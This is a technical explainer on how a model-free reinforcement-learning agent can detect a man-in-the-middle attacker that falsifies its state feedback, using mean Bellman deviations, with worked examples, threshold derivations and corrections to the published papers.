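# Detecting tampered feedback in model-free reinforcement learning with the Bellman deviation

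## Learned values, and an attacker between the agent and its environment

The Bellman deviation is a statistic that a reinforcement-learning agent can compute from its own experience to check whether its feedback still comes from the environment in which it trained. The agent, which might control a robot or an industrial process, chooses an action, observes the state that follows, and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to collect more reward. Because states and rewards are the agent's only information about the environment, an attacker who replaces them can hide what is really happening there. Many agents have no model of the environment against which to check this feedback.

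Rani and Franceschetti proposed the statistic as a test for such an attacker in *Detection of Man-in-the-Middle Attacks in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and refined and extended the test in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An agent that has learned how much reward to expect has many separate expectations, which have to agree with one another from one step to the next. The test relies on this agreement, which false feedback can break.

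### Values and how an agent learns them

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical description of such an environment. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a table P of transition probabilities, a reward function r and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. When the agent takes action u in state x, the environment moves to state x′ with probability p(x′ | x, u) and gives the agent the reward r(x, u, x′), which may have random noise added. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and much of the literature on attacks uses their vocabulary.

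The small MDP that Rani and Franceschetti simulated in 2026 is a convenient example. A walker stands on one of eleven positions, numbered −5 to 5, and at each step tries to move left, stay put or move right. It lands on the intended position with probability 0.60, one position off on either side with probability 0.15 each, and two positions off on either side with probability 0.05 each. Once the walker reaches either end, it stays there. The reward is 5 per step at the centre and falls by one with each position away from it, down to 0 at the ends.

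The discount factor settles how much the future counts: a reward that arrives t steps from now is worth γ^t of its face value. With γ = 0.4, the figure in the simulations, a reward five steps ahead counts for about one percent. The optimal Q-function, Q*(x, u), is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action u in state x and acts optimally ever after. V*(x) is the largest of these numbers over all actions, in other words the worth of being in state x at all. Since the total from now on equals the first reward plus γ times the total from the next step on, the two functions satisfy the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

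Q*(x, u) = Σ p(x′ | x, u) · [ r(x, u, x′) + γ V*(x′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states x′. For the walker, the solution puts V* at about 7.98 in the centre, 6.98 one position away and 5.72 two positions away. Staying at the centre pays 5 at once and leads, on average, to a position worth 0.60 × 7.98 + 0.30 × 6.98 + 0.10 × 5.72 ≈ 7.45. Multiply that by 0.4, add the 5, and the result is 7.98 again.

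Anyone who knows P and r can solve these equations directly. Q-learning is a way to reach the same solution without knowing either. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, starts from arbitrary values, and after each observed transition from x to x′ adjusts a single entry:

Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, u) + α · [ r + γ max Q(x′, u′) ]

α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, r is the reward just received, and the maximum is taken over the actions u′ available in the next state. The bracket contains a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Because the environment produces x′ with the correct probabilities, the updates average over them across repeated visits, and the agent doesn't need to know them. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) wrote that agents can learn this way "without requiring them to build maps of the domains", and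 proved that the table converges to Q* with probability 1. Their proof requires bounded rewards, a separate table entry for every state-action pair, infinitely many trials of every action in every state, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. For each pair, the sum of the learning rates must diverge while the sum of their squares stays finite, as happens with a rate of 1/n on the nth visit.

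Training stops after finitely many steps, so a real agent has only an estimate Q̂ and the corresponding V̂. Rani and Franceschetti allow any learning algorithm whose largest error over all state-action pairs stays, with high probability, below a bound ε that shrinks to zero as training gets longer. They also allow reward noise with infinite variance, which the theorem of Watkins and Dayan does not cover. In that case the error bound is an additional assumption, and plain Q-learning may not satisfy it.

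### The attacker in the middle

A man-in-the-middle attacker intercepts the link between agent and plant in both directions, acting as a fake plant towards the agent and as a malicious controller towards the plant. Rani and Franceschetti model the attack in stages. The agent first trains on true feedback for t_a steps and learns Q̂. The attacker then eavesdrops for t_b steps, recording states and actions without changing anything, and forms its own estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities. It cannot control the agent's actions during this time, so it may see some state-action pairs rarely or never, and the model includes no guarantee of how accurate P̂ will be.

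After the agent has learned Q̂, the attacker takes over. When the agent sends action u, the attacker intercepts it, draws a next state from its own estimated transition probabilities P̂, and reports that state to the agent. The agent chooses its next action based on the reported state, and the cycle repeats. The attacker need not have written P̂ down as a table, since P̂ stands for whatever transition probabilities its fake responses follow. Meanwhile, the attacker steers the real plant wherever it likes. How it does so doesn't affect the detection problem, because nothing from the real plant reaches the agent any more. The agent must decide whether to declare a breach from the reported trajectory and the Q̂ it learned earlier. The order of the stages matters because it gives the agent a period of untampered data from which to learn Q̂. An attacker who altered rewards during training (reward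 poisoning) would corrupt Q̂ before the agent could use it to check for tampering.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) separates attacks on the true state of the environment, the state the agent perceives, the action and the reward. The man in the middle falsifies the perceived state and replaces the action on its way to the plant. When it reports a move from x to x′ under action u in Rani and Franceschetti's model, the agent receives the reward that the true reward function assigns to that move, plus noise, so the attacker does not falsify the reward independently. Their 2023 paper averages the reward over the true next states, so errors in P̂ cannot affect it. In their 2026 paper, the reward depends on the reported next state, so an attacker who reports the wrong states too often also shifts the average reward.

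The assumption fits a system that computes its reward from its sensor readings, such as a controller that scores the temperature it reads. It fits less well when the reward is sent as a separate signal over the same link, because an attacker who could set the reward freely would have another way to make the tampered feedback consistent with the learned values.

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is a real example of such a takeover. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed its two attack routines from the code and from what he could establish about the plant. One routine targeted the system that protects the centrifuges against excess pressure. The malicious code sat inside the industrial controllers, between the legitimate control program and the electrical inputs and outputs, and at first passed every signal through. When the attack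 began, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop to the control program and the operators' screens, while it closed valves to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The legitimate program kept running on false inputs, and its outputs no longer had any effect. According to Langner, the later and better-known routine, which changed the speed of the rotors, did not use such a recording, although many accounts say it did. It only suspended the legitimate code, and any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last values in the controller's memory.

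### Three degrees of knowledge

A 21-second loop runs on regardless of what the controller does. This is the weakness of all replay attacks, in which the attacker plays back a recording of normal operation and needs no understanding of the plant. The controller can add a small random signal, a watermark, to its commands: the real plant responds to it and the recording does not. (A recording of genuine transitions may still satisfy a check on average values.)

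At the other extreme, in a statistical-duplicate attack, the attacker knows the plant's dynamics perfectly and can generate fake readings with exactly the right statistics for as long as it wants. If the attacker also sees the controller's commands, no test of the feedback can distinguish the fake readings from real ones. Defences therefore rely on the attacker not seeing the commands, or on the controller changing the system in ways the attacker does not know about.

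Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, considered an attacker with perfect knowledge unrealistic in many practical situations, and introduced one who sees everything on the link but must learn the dynamics by watching. A watermark doesn't help against this attacker, who reads it off the command and feeds it through the simulation. The defender can instead try to exploit errors in the attacker's learned model. Rani and Franceschetti assume the same kind of attacker, and their test derives from this earlier work, in which the defender did have a model of the plant.

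### Detection with a model of the plant

The simplest plant that Khojasteh and colleagues studied has a single number as its state. The next state is X′ = aX + U + W, where a is a fixed constant, U is the controller's command, and W is random noise with a variance that both sides know. The controller knows a, but the attacker has to estimate it, and arrives at â after L steps of eavesdropping. At every step the controller can subtract its prediction from the reported state, which leaves Y′ − aY − U, where Y and Y′ are successive reports. If the reports are genuine, this remainder is the noise W. If they come from the attacker's simulation, it is noise plus (â − a)Y, which is the attacker's estimation error multiplied by the fake state.

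The test compares the average squared remainder with the variance of the noise and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than a tolerance δ. In the long run, the fake readings add excess variance equal to the squared error in the attacker's estimate, (â − a)², times the average squared size of the readings. The attacker escapes detection if this product is smaller than δ. In one simulation, a was 1, the noise variance was 1, δ was 0.1, and the controller cancelled 88 percent of the state at each step. With those settings, an attacker only has to know a to within about 0.3. Over 500 simulated runs, an attacker who had watched for only 8 steps deceived the controller more often than one who replayed a recording of 20 steps. After 400 steps of watching, the attacker's success rate approached one as the test window grew.

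In *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020) proved limits for linear plants with Gaussian noise that apply to any detection strategy, not only the variance test. The expected time to a confident decision is roughly log(1/ε) divided by the attacker's average squared prediction error relative to the noise, where ε here sets the permitted probability of a wrong decision. A classical sequential test, which accumulates the likelihood ratio of "attack" to "no attack" until it crosses a threshold, achieves this time against an attacker who stops learning at the takeover. Rangi and colleagues also showed that, for a wide range of learning algorithms, an attacker must first eavesdrop for a time at least proportional to D/log(1/ε) to stay hidden for D steps. An attacker who learns the dynamics exactly stays hidden indefinitely.

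All of this work assumes that the controller knows the true dynamics, on the grounds that someone has tuned it to its plant for much longer than the attacker has been watching. This is plausible for a factory but less so for a machine that learns while it operates. Khojasteh and colleagues themselves called it more realistic for neither side to know the plant. They left that case open, remarking that standard adaptive control would give the controller no advantage there.

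### What remains without a model

A model-free agent cannot compute the remainder Y′ − aY − U or anything like it. In an MDP, it would need to predict how often each next state should follow and compare that with the reports. When the walker is at the centre and tries to stay put, an agent that knows P expects a slip of two positions about one time in ten. If the reports show such slips one time in five over a few hundred visits, something is wrong. The Q-learner has no expected frequency to compare with the reports. Its table holds 33 values, one for each combination of eleven positions and three actions, whereas the table of transition probabilities has 363 entries.

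In a world this small, a designer could have the agent also count transitions during training. The agent would then have a model, and comparing transition frequencies would be enough to detect tampering. Detection is harder for an agent that keeps only its values, as many do when there are too many states for a full transition table to be practical.

Each entry of Q̂ approximates an average over next states, weighted by the true transition probabilities. For this reason, Rani and Franceschetti describe the Q-function as "an implicit model of the system". The model is heavily compressed. Each entry summarizes eleven probabilities in a single number, and the agent cannot recover the probabilities from it. But the agent can notice when new experience no longer averages out to that number.

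Suppose the attacker has watched the walker too briefly and overestimates how often it slips at the centre. The attacker assigns a probability of 0.40 to staying put (the true value is 0.60), 0.20 to a slip of one position on each side, and 0.10 to a slip of two on each side. Each state it reports is possible and looks normal by itself, but the reported next positions are worth 7.13 on average, while the real ones are worth 7.45. With the reward of 5 and the discount of 0.4, staying at the centre now comes to 7.85, while an agent with accurate values expects 7.98. The agent can detect this shortfall of 0.13 without knowing the true probability, provided that it visits the centre often enough for the noise to average out and that the errors in its own table are small enough not to mask it.

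## How the Bellman deviation is computed and what it converges to

The walker's shortfall of 0.13 at the centre is an average, and the agent never observes an average directly. It observes single moves, each with a reward and a next state, and has to build the average from them. Suppose that the agent takes action j in state i, receives the reward r and then observes the state x′. The Bellman deviation of this transition is

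d = Q̂(i, j) − r − γV̂(x′)

The Bellman deviation is the value the agent expected minus the value it got from the transition. A positive deviation means that things went worse than expected, and a negative one means that they went better. The reward r is the number the agent received, including any noise, because the agent cannot separate the noise from the true reward.

The deviation d is the temporal-difference error with its sign reversed. Q-learning updates its table by Q(i, j) ← Q(i, j) − α·d, so a Q-learner already computes d at every training step. For the test, however, Q̂ has to stay fixed. If the agent kept learning from fake feedback, its table would move towards the Q-values of the attacker's simulated environment. The deviations would then average out to zero again, and the evidence of the attack would fade.

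### A two-state example

The walker has too many states for hand calculation, so this example uses a smaller MDP. A machine is in either a good state G or a bad state B, and the agent's only action is to keep it running. A step that starts in G earns a reward of 1, and a step that starts in B earns 0. The discount factor γ is 0.5. From G, the machine stays in G with probability 0.9 and drops to B with probability 0.1. From B, it moves to G or stays in B with probability 0.5 each.

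With a single action, Q* and V* are the same, and the Bellman equation becomes two equations with two unknowns:

V(G) = 1 + 0.5 · [0.9 V(G) + 0.1 V(B)]

V(B) = 0 + 0.5 · [0.5 V(G) + 0.5 V(B)]

The equation for B gives V(B) = V(G)/3. Putting this into the equation for G yields V(G) = 1.875 and V(B) = 0.625.

The attacker has learned the behaviour of B correctly but underestimates how long the machine stays in G. In its simulation, G persists with probability 0.7 and gives way to B with probability 0.3. If the agent has learned the values exactly, there are four possible transitions with the following deviations:

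| Transition | Deviation | True probability | Attacker's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G to G | 1.875 − 1 − 0.9375 = −0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| G to B | 1.875 − 1 − 0.3125 = 0.5625 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B to G | 0.625 − 0 − 0.9375 = −0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to B | 0.625 − 0 − 0.3125 = 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attack produces only deviations that the real machine could also produce, but at different frequencies. On the real machine, the deviations at G average 0.9 × (−0.0625) + 0.1 × 0.5625 = 0. In the attacker's simulation, they average 0.7 × (−0.0625) + 0.3 × 0.5625 = 0.125. At B, the average is zero in both cases because the attacker simulates B correctly.

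### The algorithm

The test uses two tables, a running sum of deviations and a count of visits, each with one entry per state-action pair. In the 2026 version by Rani and Franceschetti, the agent goes through the trajectory under test and, for each transition, adds the deviation to the sum for the pair (i, j) and raises that pair's count by one. At the end it discards the pairs visited too rarely and divides each remaining sum by its count to get the pair's mean Bellman deviation. The agent declares a breach if the largest absolute value of these means exceeds a threshold, which depends on how accurate Q̂ is.

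For the walker, this comes to 33 sums and 33 counts, so the test takes very little computation. It requires the agent to return to the same pairs repeatedly. In a continuous state space the agent almost never does, and Rani's *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection of Man-In-The-Middle-Attacks* treats linear systems with a separate algorithm.

Discarding rarely visited pairs matters because the final step looks for the largest mean, and a mean over few visits can be large by chance. If the agent has visited G only once and the machine happened to drop to B, the mean at G is 0.5625, more than four times the drift that the attack causes, even though the feedback is genuine. Even ten visits can be too few. Seven stays and three drops give a mean of exactly 0.125, the long-run figure under attack, and a genuine machine drops to B at least three times in ten visits about 7 percent of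 the time. With many pairs in the table, the largest mean will tend to be one inflated by chance. The published algorithm prunes rarely visited pairs but gives no rule for how many visits are enough.

The 2023 version of Rani and Franceschetti's algorithm has no pruning, so it divides zero by zero for any pair the agent has never visited. More seriously, the printed algorithm compares the largest signed mean with the threshold, while the theorem meant to justify it concerns the largest absolute mean. This looks like a slip, but a detector built from the printed version would miss any mean that is large but negative.

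In the two-state example, suppose the attacker now gets G right but makes B recover too easily, moving to G with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The mean at B becomes 0.9 × (−0.3125) + 0.1 × 0.3125 = −0.25, while the mean at G stays at zero. The largest signed mean is zero, so the 2023 algorithm reports no breach at any positive threshold. The largest absolute mean is 0.25, twice as large as in the attack on G. Negative means arise when the fake feedback looks better than the truth, which may well happen when an attacker wants a failing plant to appear healthy. The 2026 algorithm takes absolute values, so it covers both positive and negative means.

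### Why the deviations keep their sign

Taking the absolute value at the end is harmless, but taking it, or squaring, at each transition would spoil the test. A single deviation mixes a possible inconsistency with the ordinary randomness of the next state. Positive and negative surprises cancel in a signed average, and only the inconsistency is left. Squares cannot cancel. At any pair, the mean squared deviation on genuine feedback converges to

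(mean deviation)² + γ² · (variance of V̂ at the next state)

plus the variance of the reward, if the reward is random (and a further term if the random part of the reward goes together with the next state). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves this decomposition for fixed rewards and a smoothed version of the maximum in the Bellman equation. The proof needs nothing beyond the fact that the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so it carries over to the ordinary maximum. More data does not remove the variance term. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) puts it, the naive squared estimate is incorrect "even with infinite data".

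Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the double-sampling problem, and they encountered it in training rather than in detection. An obvious way to learn values is to choose the Q̂ that minimizes the squared Bellman error, which is the squared gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation. But the variance term also depends on Q̂, so minimizing the squared deviations over the data favours tables in which the possible next states have similar values, whether or not they really do. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, proposed drawing two independent next states from the same state-action pair. The expected product of the two deviations is then the square of the mean deviation, because the random parts are independent and cancel on average. An agent can do this in a simulator that it can reset at will, but usually not with a log of past experience from a large environment.

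In the two-state example, the mean squared deviation on the real machine is about 0.035 at G and 0.098 at B, even though the values at both states are perfectly accurate. The attack on G raises the figure there to 0.098, the same as at B, where there is no tampering. A single threshold for squared deviations therefore can't flag the tampering at G without also flagging B.

An agent could try to avoid this problem by recording a separate baseline for each state during training. That would detect the attack on G but not an attack on B. Both deviations at B have magnitude 0.3125, so their square is 0.098 on every visit, and the mean square would stay the same however often the attacker let B recover. The signed mean would change with the recovery rate, from −0.3125 at one extreme to 0.3125 at the other.

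Averaging the gap in the Bellman equation before taking its magnitude avoids the problem without a simulator, as long as the agent visits the same pairs repeatedly. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) relies on the same property to evaluate policies from recorded data. It multiplies the gap by a weighting function before averaging, and does not square it. This average is linear in the gap, so it can be estimated from ordinary observed transitions. The mean Bellman deviation of a single pair is, up to scaling, the special case in which the weight is one at that pair and zero everywhere else.

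A single signed average of all the deviations would be simpler than a separate mean for each pair, but it could miss tampering because drifts at different pairs can offset each other. For a fixed policy, a lemma in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* relates such an average to the error in the predicted total reward: the two are equal when the signed Bellman error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits (with later visits discounted) and divided by 1 − γ.

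Suppose the attacker simulates the two-state machine at half speed, so that it leaves G with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.25. The simulated machine still spends five sixths of its time in G, as the real one does. The mean deviation is about −0.031 at G and 0.156 at B. These cancel exactly in the overall average because the machine is in G five times as often as in B, but computing the mean separately for each state reveals the attack at B.

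### What the mean tends to without an attack

The Markov property means that each time the agent takes action j in state i, the next state is a fresh draw from the same probabilities, regardless of how the agent got there. The next states at those moments are therefore independent draws from one distribution, even though successive states of the trajectory depend on each other. By the law of large numbers, the average of many such draws converges to the expected value.

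Write p for the list of true transition probabilities from the pair (i, j), r for the list of rewards on the way to each possible next state, and v and v̂ for the lists of true and estimated values of those states. The product pv stands for the sum of p(x′)V*(x′) over all next states, and the other products work the same way. As visits to the pair accumulate, the average reward converges to pr, the average of V̂ at the next state converges to pv̂, and the reward noise averages out to zero. The mean Bellman deviation therefore converges to

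Q̂ − p(r + γv̂)

This is already the full answer, but it hides the role of the agent's errors. The Bellman equation says that Q* = p(r + γv). Subtracting Q* and adding p(r + γv) changes nothing, and after the reward terms cancel, the limit reads

(Q̂ − Q*) + γp(v − v̂)

The term Q̂ − Q* is the agent's error about the state-action pair itself. If the agent overestimates the pair's value, the feedback is worse than expected on average, which raises the mean. The term γp(v − v̂) comes from errors about the states that follow. If the agent overestimates their values, each transition appears better than it is, which lowers the mean. Both terms are zero when the table is exact, so a nonzero mean on untampered feedback is due to imperfect learning.

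These errors can partly cancel. If the agent overrates every pair by the same amount c, the limit is only (1 − γ)c. With a discount factor of 0.99, a table that is too high by 1 everywhere has mean deviations of 0.01. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) warns about this kind of gap between consistency and accuracy, and calls the Bellman error a poor replacement for the error in the values. It studied deterministic environments, where double sampling is not an issue, so its warning does not depend on that problem. Small deviations on clean data are therefore no evidence that the agent's Q̂ is close to Q*. The agent knows neither Q* nor v, so it cannot compute the two parts separately, and the threshold has to allow for their worst combination.

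### What the mean tends to under attack

During an attack, the reported next states follow the attacker's probabilities p̂. The same averaging argument applies with p̂ in place of p, so the mean converges to Q̂ − p̂(r + γv̂). Here too, subtracting Q* and adding p(r + γv) brings out the separate influences:

(Q̂ − Q*) + γp̂(v − v̂) + (p − p̂)(r + γv)

The part Q̂ − Q* is the same as before, because the attack doesn't change the agent's table. The error about the following states is now weighted by the attacker's probabilities, because the agent evaluates the states that the attacker reports. The new part, (p − p̂)(r + γv), is the value drift. It is the average worth of the next state under the true probabilities minus its average worth under the attacker's. The worth of a next state is the reward for getting there plus its discounted value. If the attacker reports bad states too often, the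 drift is positive.

In the two-state example, the reward depends only on the state where a step starts, so the attacker's error doesn't affect it. The drift at G is 0.5 × [(0.9 − 0.7) × 1.875 + (0.1 − 0.3) × 0.625] = 0.125. At B the attacker's probabilities are correct, so the drift is zero. Both drifts match the averages of the single deviations.

A real agent would have slightly wrong values. Suppose that it has learned Q̂(G) = 1.9 and Q̂(B) = 0.6, an error of 0.025 in each. The means then converge as follows:

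| State | Exact values, no attack | Exact values, attack | Learned values, no attack | Learned values, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0.125 | 0.015 | 0.145 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −0.025 | −0.025 |

With honest feedback, the mean at G is 0.015, which is the agent's error about G (0.025) minus 0.01 for its errors about the next states. At B, the errors about the two possible next states cancel, so the mean equals the agent's error about B, −0.025. The attack does not change the mean at B because the attacker simulates B correctly.

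At G the attack moves the mean by 0.13, slightly more than the drift of 0.125, because the agent measures the attacker's errors with its own value estimates. Subtracting one limit from the other gives (p − p̂)(r + γv̂), where v̂ is the estimated value. Rani and Franceschetti define this gap with the true value v, which is exact only if the agent's estimates are exact. Two later theorems in the same paper, on attacks that begin late or are intermittent, also print γp(v − v̂) for the attack case where the derivation gives γp̂(v − v̂). These inaccuracies matter little, because either expression is at most γ times the agent's largest value error and the guarantees depend only on that bound.

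### Rewards that depend on the next state, and rewards with an offset

The 2023 theory averages the reward over the true next states, so its drift is only γ(p − p̂)v. The 2026 version adds the term (p − p̂)r, which is zero if the reward is the same for every next state, because p and p̂ both sum to one.

Otherwise, it can make a large difference. If the machine in the example instead earns 1 whenever it arrives in G and nothing when it arrives in B, the values become 1.75 for G and 1.25 for B. When the attacker again lets G persist with probability 0.7, the drift at G is 0.25, of which the reward contributes 0.2 and the discounted values contribute 0.05. The 2023 formula would include only the 0.05. False states are much easier to detect here because part of the loss appears immediately in the reward, rather than only in the discounted values.

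Both versions of the attack model exclude an attacker who can also alter the reward signal, but such an attack would shift the statistic too. If the attacker leaves the states alone and adds a constant c to every reward, every deviation falls by c because the reward enters it with a minus sign. Every mean therefore also falls by c. With exact values and c = 0.1, the means at G and B both converge to −0.1. The offset shifts the means by its full amount, whereas an error in the transition probabilities shifts them only to the extent that the next states differ in value. The sign of the offset again matters for the 2023 algorithm, which would miss an attacker who increases the rewards but detect one who reduces them.

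### How much noise the limits allow

All these limits are taken as the number of visits to a particular state-action pair grows, not as the trajectory gets longer. An agent that always chooses the action it rates best collects deviations for only one action in each state, which covers 11 of the walker's 33 pairs. The walker also cannot leave the ends of its environment, so in a single endless run it would eventually get stuck at one of them and stop visiting the centre. Unless the agent explores and restarts from time to time, the limits for the remaining pairs have no bearing on what it observes.

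The theory allows the reward noise to have infinite variance, which happens when extreme values are not rare enough for the variance to be finite. The noise must be independent from step to step and have a mean of zero. The law of large numbers needs only a finite mean, so the average noise still tends to zero. Squared deviations would have no finite limit, which is another reason to avoid them. Rani and Franceschetti call the tolerance for infinite variance "an analytical strength rather than a limitation", and point to the impulsive disturbances that are common in networked control.

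However, this guarantee holds only in the limit. The law of large numbers ensures that the mean converges but doesn't specify how many visits this takes. If the noise has finite variance, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, so a hundred times as many visits reduce it tenfold. If the noise is symmetric and its chance of exceeding a large size x falls off as x^(−1.5), its mean is zero but its variance is infinite, and the typical error shrinks only with the cube root. The same tenfold reduction then takes a thousand times as many visits, and heavier tails require even more. Because the theorem covers every noise distribution with mean zero, no single number of visits is enough for all of them. The simulated walker received deterministic rewards, so the published experiments don't show how the test performs with such noise.

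## Where the threshold comes from

The agent can't compute what a mean Bellman deviation should be, with or without an attack. But if it has a bound on the error in every table entry, it can compute how far those errors could push a mean from zero. A mean farther from zero than that must have another cause.

### The two bounds

Let ε be the largest absolute difference between Q̂ and Q* over all state-action pairs. When the feedback is genuine, the mean Bellman deviation at a pair converges to (Q̂ − Q*) + γp(v − v̂). By definition, the first term is at most ε in absolute value.

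The other part involves the values of states, so it needs a bound on V̂ − V*. This takes a short argument, because the agent's table may rank the actions in the wrong order. Let u be the action that is truly best in state x. Then V̂(x) is at least Q̂(x, u), which is at least Q*(x, u) − ε, which equals V*(x) − ε. Exchanging the roles of Q̂ and Q* shows that V̂(x) is at most V*(x) + ε. The product p(v − v̂) is an average of such errors, so it cannot exceed ε either, and the discount factor reduces it to γε. Altogether, without an attack,

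|mean deviation| ≤ (1 + γ)ε

During an attack, the errors about the next states have the weights p̂ instead of p. These are also probabilities, so the agent's errors still contribute at most (1 + γ)ε. In the worst case they work against the value drift and hide part of it, which leaves

|mean deviation| ≥ |value drift| − (1 + γ)ε

The two ranges are separate if the drift is larger than 2(1 + γ)ε. Genuine feedback then keeps the mean below a level that an attack is certain to exceed. Rani and Franceschetti call this the information-advantage condition, since it requires the agent's errors to be small compared with the effect of the attacker's. In their 2026 version, it reads

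Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄

where Φ_min is the smallest absolute value drift over all state-action pairs, and ε̄ is an upper estimate of ε. Like the limits it comes from, the condition ignores sampling noise.

In the two-state example, γ is 0.5. If the agent knows that its values are accurate to within 0.02, its errors can move a mean by at most 1.5 × 0.02 = 0.03. The agent is then certain to detect a drift above 0.06. The attacker who lowers the probability that the good state G persists from 0.9 to 0.7 causes a drift of 0.125 there.

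### Two published thresholds

When the ranges are separate, any threshold between them works. Rani and Franceschetti chose the lower end of the gap in 2026 and the upper end in 2023. The 2026 threshold is (1 + γ)ε̄, the most that the agent's own errors can produce. The 2023 threshold is the least that an attack can produce:

φσ − (1 + γ)ε̄

Here the product φσ replaces the value drift. The factor φ, which Rani and Franceschetti call the discernibility of the system, is γ times the standard deviation of the optimal values across the states. If all states have the same optimal value, φ is zero, and reporting the wrong state does not change the discounted values.

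The factor σ measures the attacker's model error. It is a singular value of the matrix P − P̂, which has one row for each state-action pair and one column for each next state. Multiplying this matrix by a list of state values gives the error in the expected next value at every pair. The smallest singular value is the smallest ratio of the length of the result to the length of the list, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. It is always zero for this matrix because every row of P and P̂ sums to one, so a list with the same value for every state produces no error. Rani and Franceschetti therefore take σ to be the second-smallest singular value, which is the smallest ratio among lists that average to zero. Subtracting the average from v gives such a list.

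In the example, the optimal values 1.875 and 0.625 have a standard deviation of 0.625, so φ is 0.3125. The matrix P − P̂ has the row (0.2, −0.2) for G and a row of zeros for the bad state B, which makes σ about 0.283. Their product is 0.088, a correct but cautious lower bound on the true drift of 0.125. With ε̄ = 0.02 the two versions compare as follows:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | φσ − (1 + γ)ε̄ = 0.058 | (1 + γ)ε̄ = 0.03 |
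| What the agent must estimate | Its value error, the spread of the values, the attacker's model error | Its value error |
| Condition for guaranteed detection | 0.088 > 0.06, holds | 0 > 0.06, fails |

Estimating σ is the main practical obstacle to using the 2023 threshold. The agent can approximate φ from its own V̂, but σ depends on the true transition probabilities, which a model-free agent lacks, and on the attacker's estimates, which it has never seen. The theorem still holds if σ is underestimated, and Rani and Franceschetti suggest obtaining an underestimate by bootstrap methods, which measure uncertainty by resampling data. However, the agent's data from before the attack contain no information about how long the attacker has been eavesdropping or how well the attacker has learned.

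If the agent overestimates the attacker's error, it sets the threshold too high. Suppose it prepares for the attacker in the table, but the real attacker is more accurate and lets G persist with probability 0.82, so the drift is only 0.05. An agent with exact values would miss this attack at the 2023 threshold of 0.058 but detect it at a threshold of 0.03. The most cautious estimate that still satisfies the 2023 condition is φσ = 2(1 + γ)ε̄, which makes the 2023 threshold (1 + γ)ε̄, the same as in 2026.

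Another advantage of the 2026 threshold is that the bound on genuine feedback doesn't involve the attacker. The information-advantage condition therefore affects only whether detection is certain, and in the limit the test raises no false alarms whether or not the condition holds.

### An error in the 2023 constant

The step from σ to a single large deviation also contains a mistake when the agent has more than one action. The singular value gives the Euclidean length of the error vector, but the test uses the vector's largest entry. With N states and M actions, the vector has NM entries, one per state-action pair, so its largest entry is at least its length divided by √(NM). The printed definition of φ divides by √N instead, which is correct only for M = 1. The claimed lower bound can therefore be too high by a factor of up to √M, or about 1.7 for the walker's three actions.

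A variant of the two-state machine shows that this can break the guarantee. Suppose the attacker underestimates the chance of being in G at the next step by 0.2 from both states, so that G persists with probability 0.7 and B recovers with probability 0.3. The drift is 0.125 at both states, and the 2023 formula gives exactly that. If the agent gets a second button that does the same as the first, the machine and the attack are unchanged and every drift is still 0.125. But the matrix now has four equal rows instead of two, so σ rises from 0.4 to 0.566 and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.177 on the largest drift. With ε̄ = 0.02, the threshold is 0.147. An agent with exact values would record means of 0.125 and declare no breach, although the 2023 condition holds comfortably. Dividing by √(NM) restores the correct figure of 0.125.

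Even with the right constant, σ is often uninformative. It is zero unless the attacker's errors affect every direction in which the values could vary, which requires errors at at least N − 1 pairs when there are N states. The attacker who misjudges only how often the walker slips when it tries to stay at the centre causes a drift of 0.13. But P − P̂ then has a single nonzero row, so ten of its eleven singular values are zero, and so is the 2023 bound on the drift.

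### Is the condition necessary?

Both papers state that the information-advantage condition is necessary and sufficient for the algorithm to guarantee detection without false alarms. The proofs establish that it is sufficient (apart from the constant just discussed), but the two-state example shows that it is not necessary in the 2026 version. The attacker simulates B correctly, so the drift at B is zero and Φ_min is zero, whereas the condition requires Φ_min to exceed 0.06. Yet with ε̄ = 0.02, the mean at G is at least 0.125 − 0.03 = 0.095 in the long run, more than three times the threshold of 0.03, so the algorithm is certain to detect the attack.

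The reason is that Φ_min is a minimum over state-action pairs, while the algorithm reacts to the maximum. A single pair with no drift therefore violates the condition, even if another pair drifts enough to trigger the alarm. Pairs with no drift are common. Rani and Franceschetti's attacker estimates probabilities by counting transitions, so its estimate is exact after one observation for any transition that always has the same outcome. Once it has seen the walker take an action at an end position, where the walker can only stay, Φ_min is zero from then on, however poor the other estimates are.

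The 2026 theorem applies "when the agent uses any arbitrary policy", which partly explains the minimum. A policy determines which pairs the agent visits. If the attacker errs only about the action "left" at the centre, an agent that always tries to stay there will never collect deviations from that pair. A guarantee for every policy therefore can't rely on the largest drift in the whole table. The same problem arises when the simulated walker gets stuck at an end that the attacker simulates correctly, because every further deviation then comes from a pair without drift.

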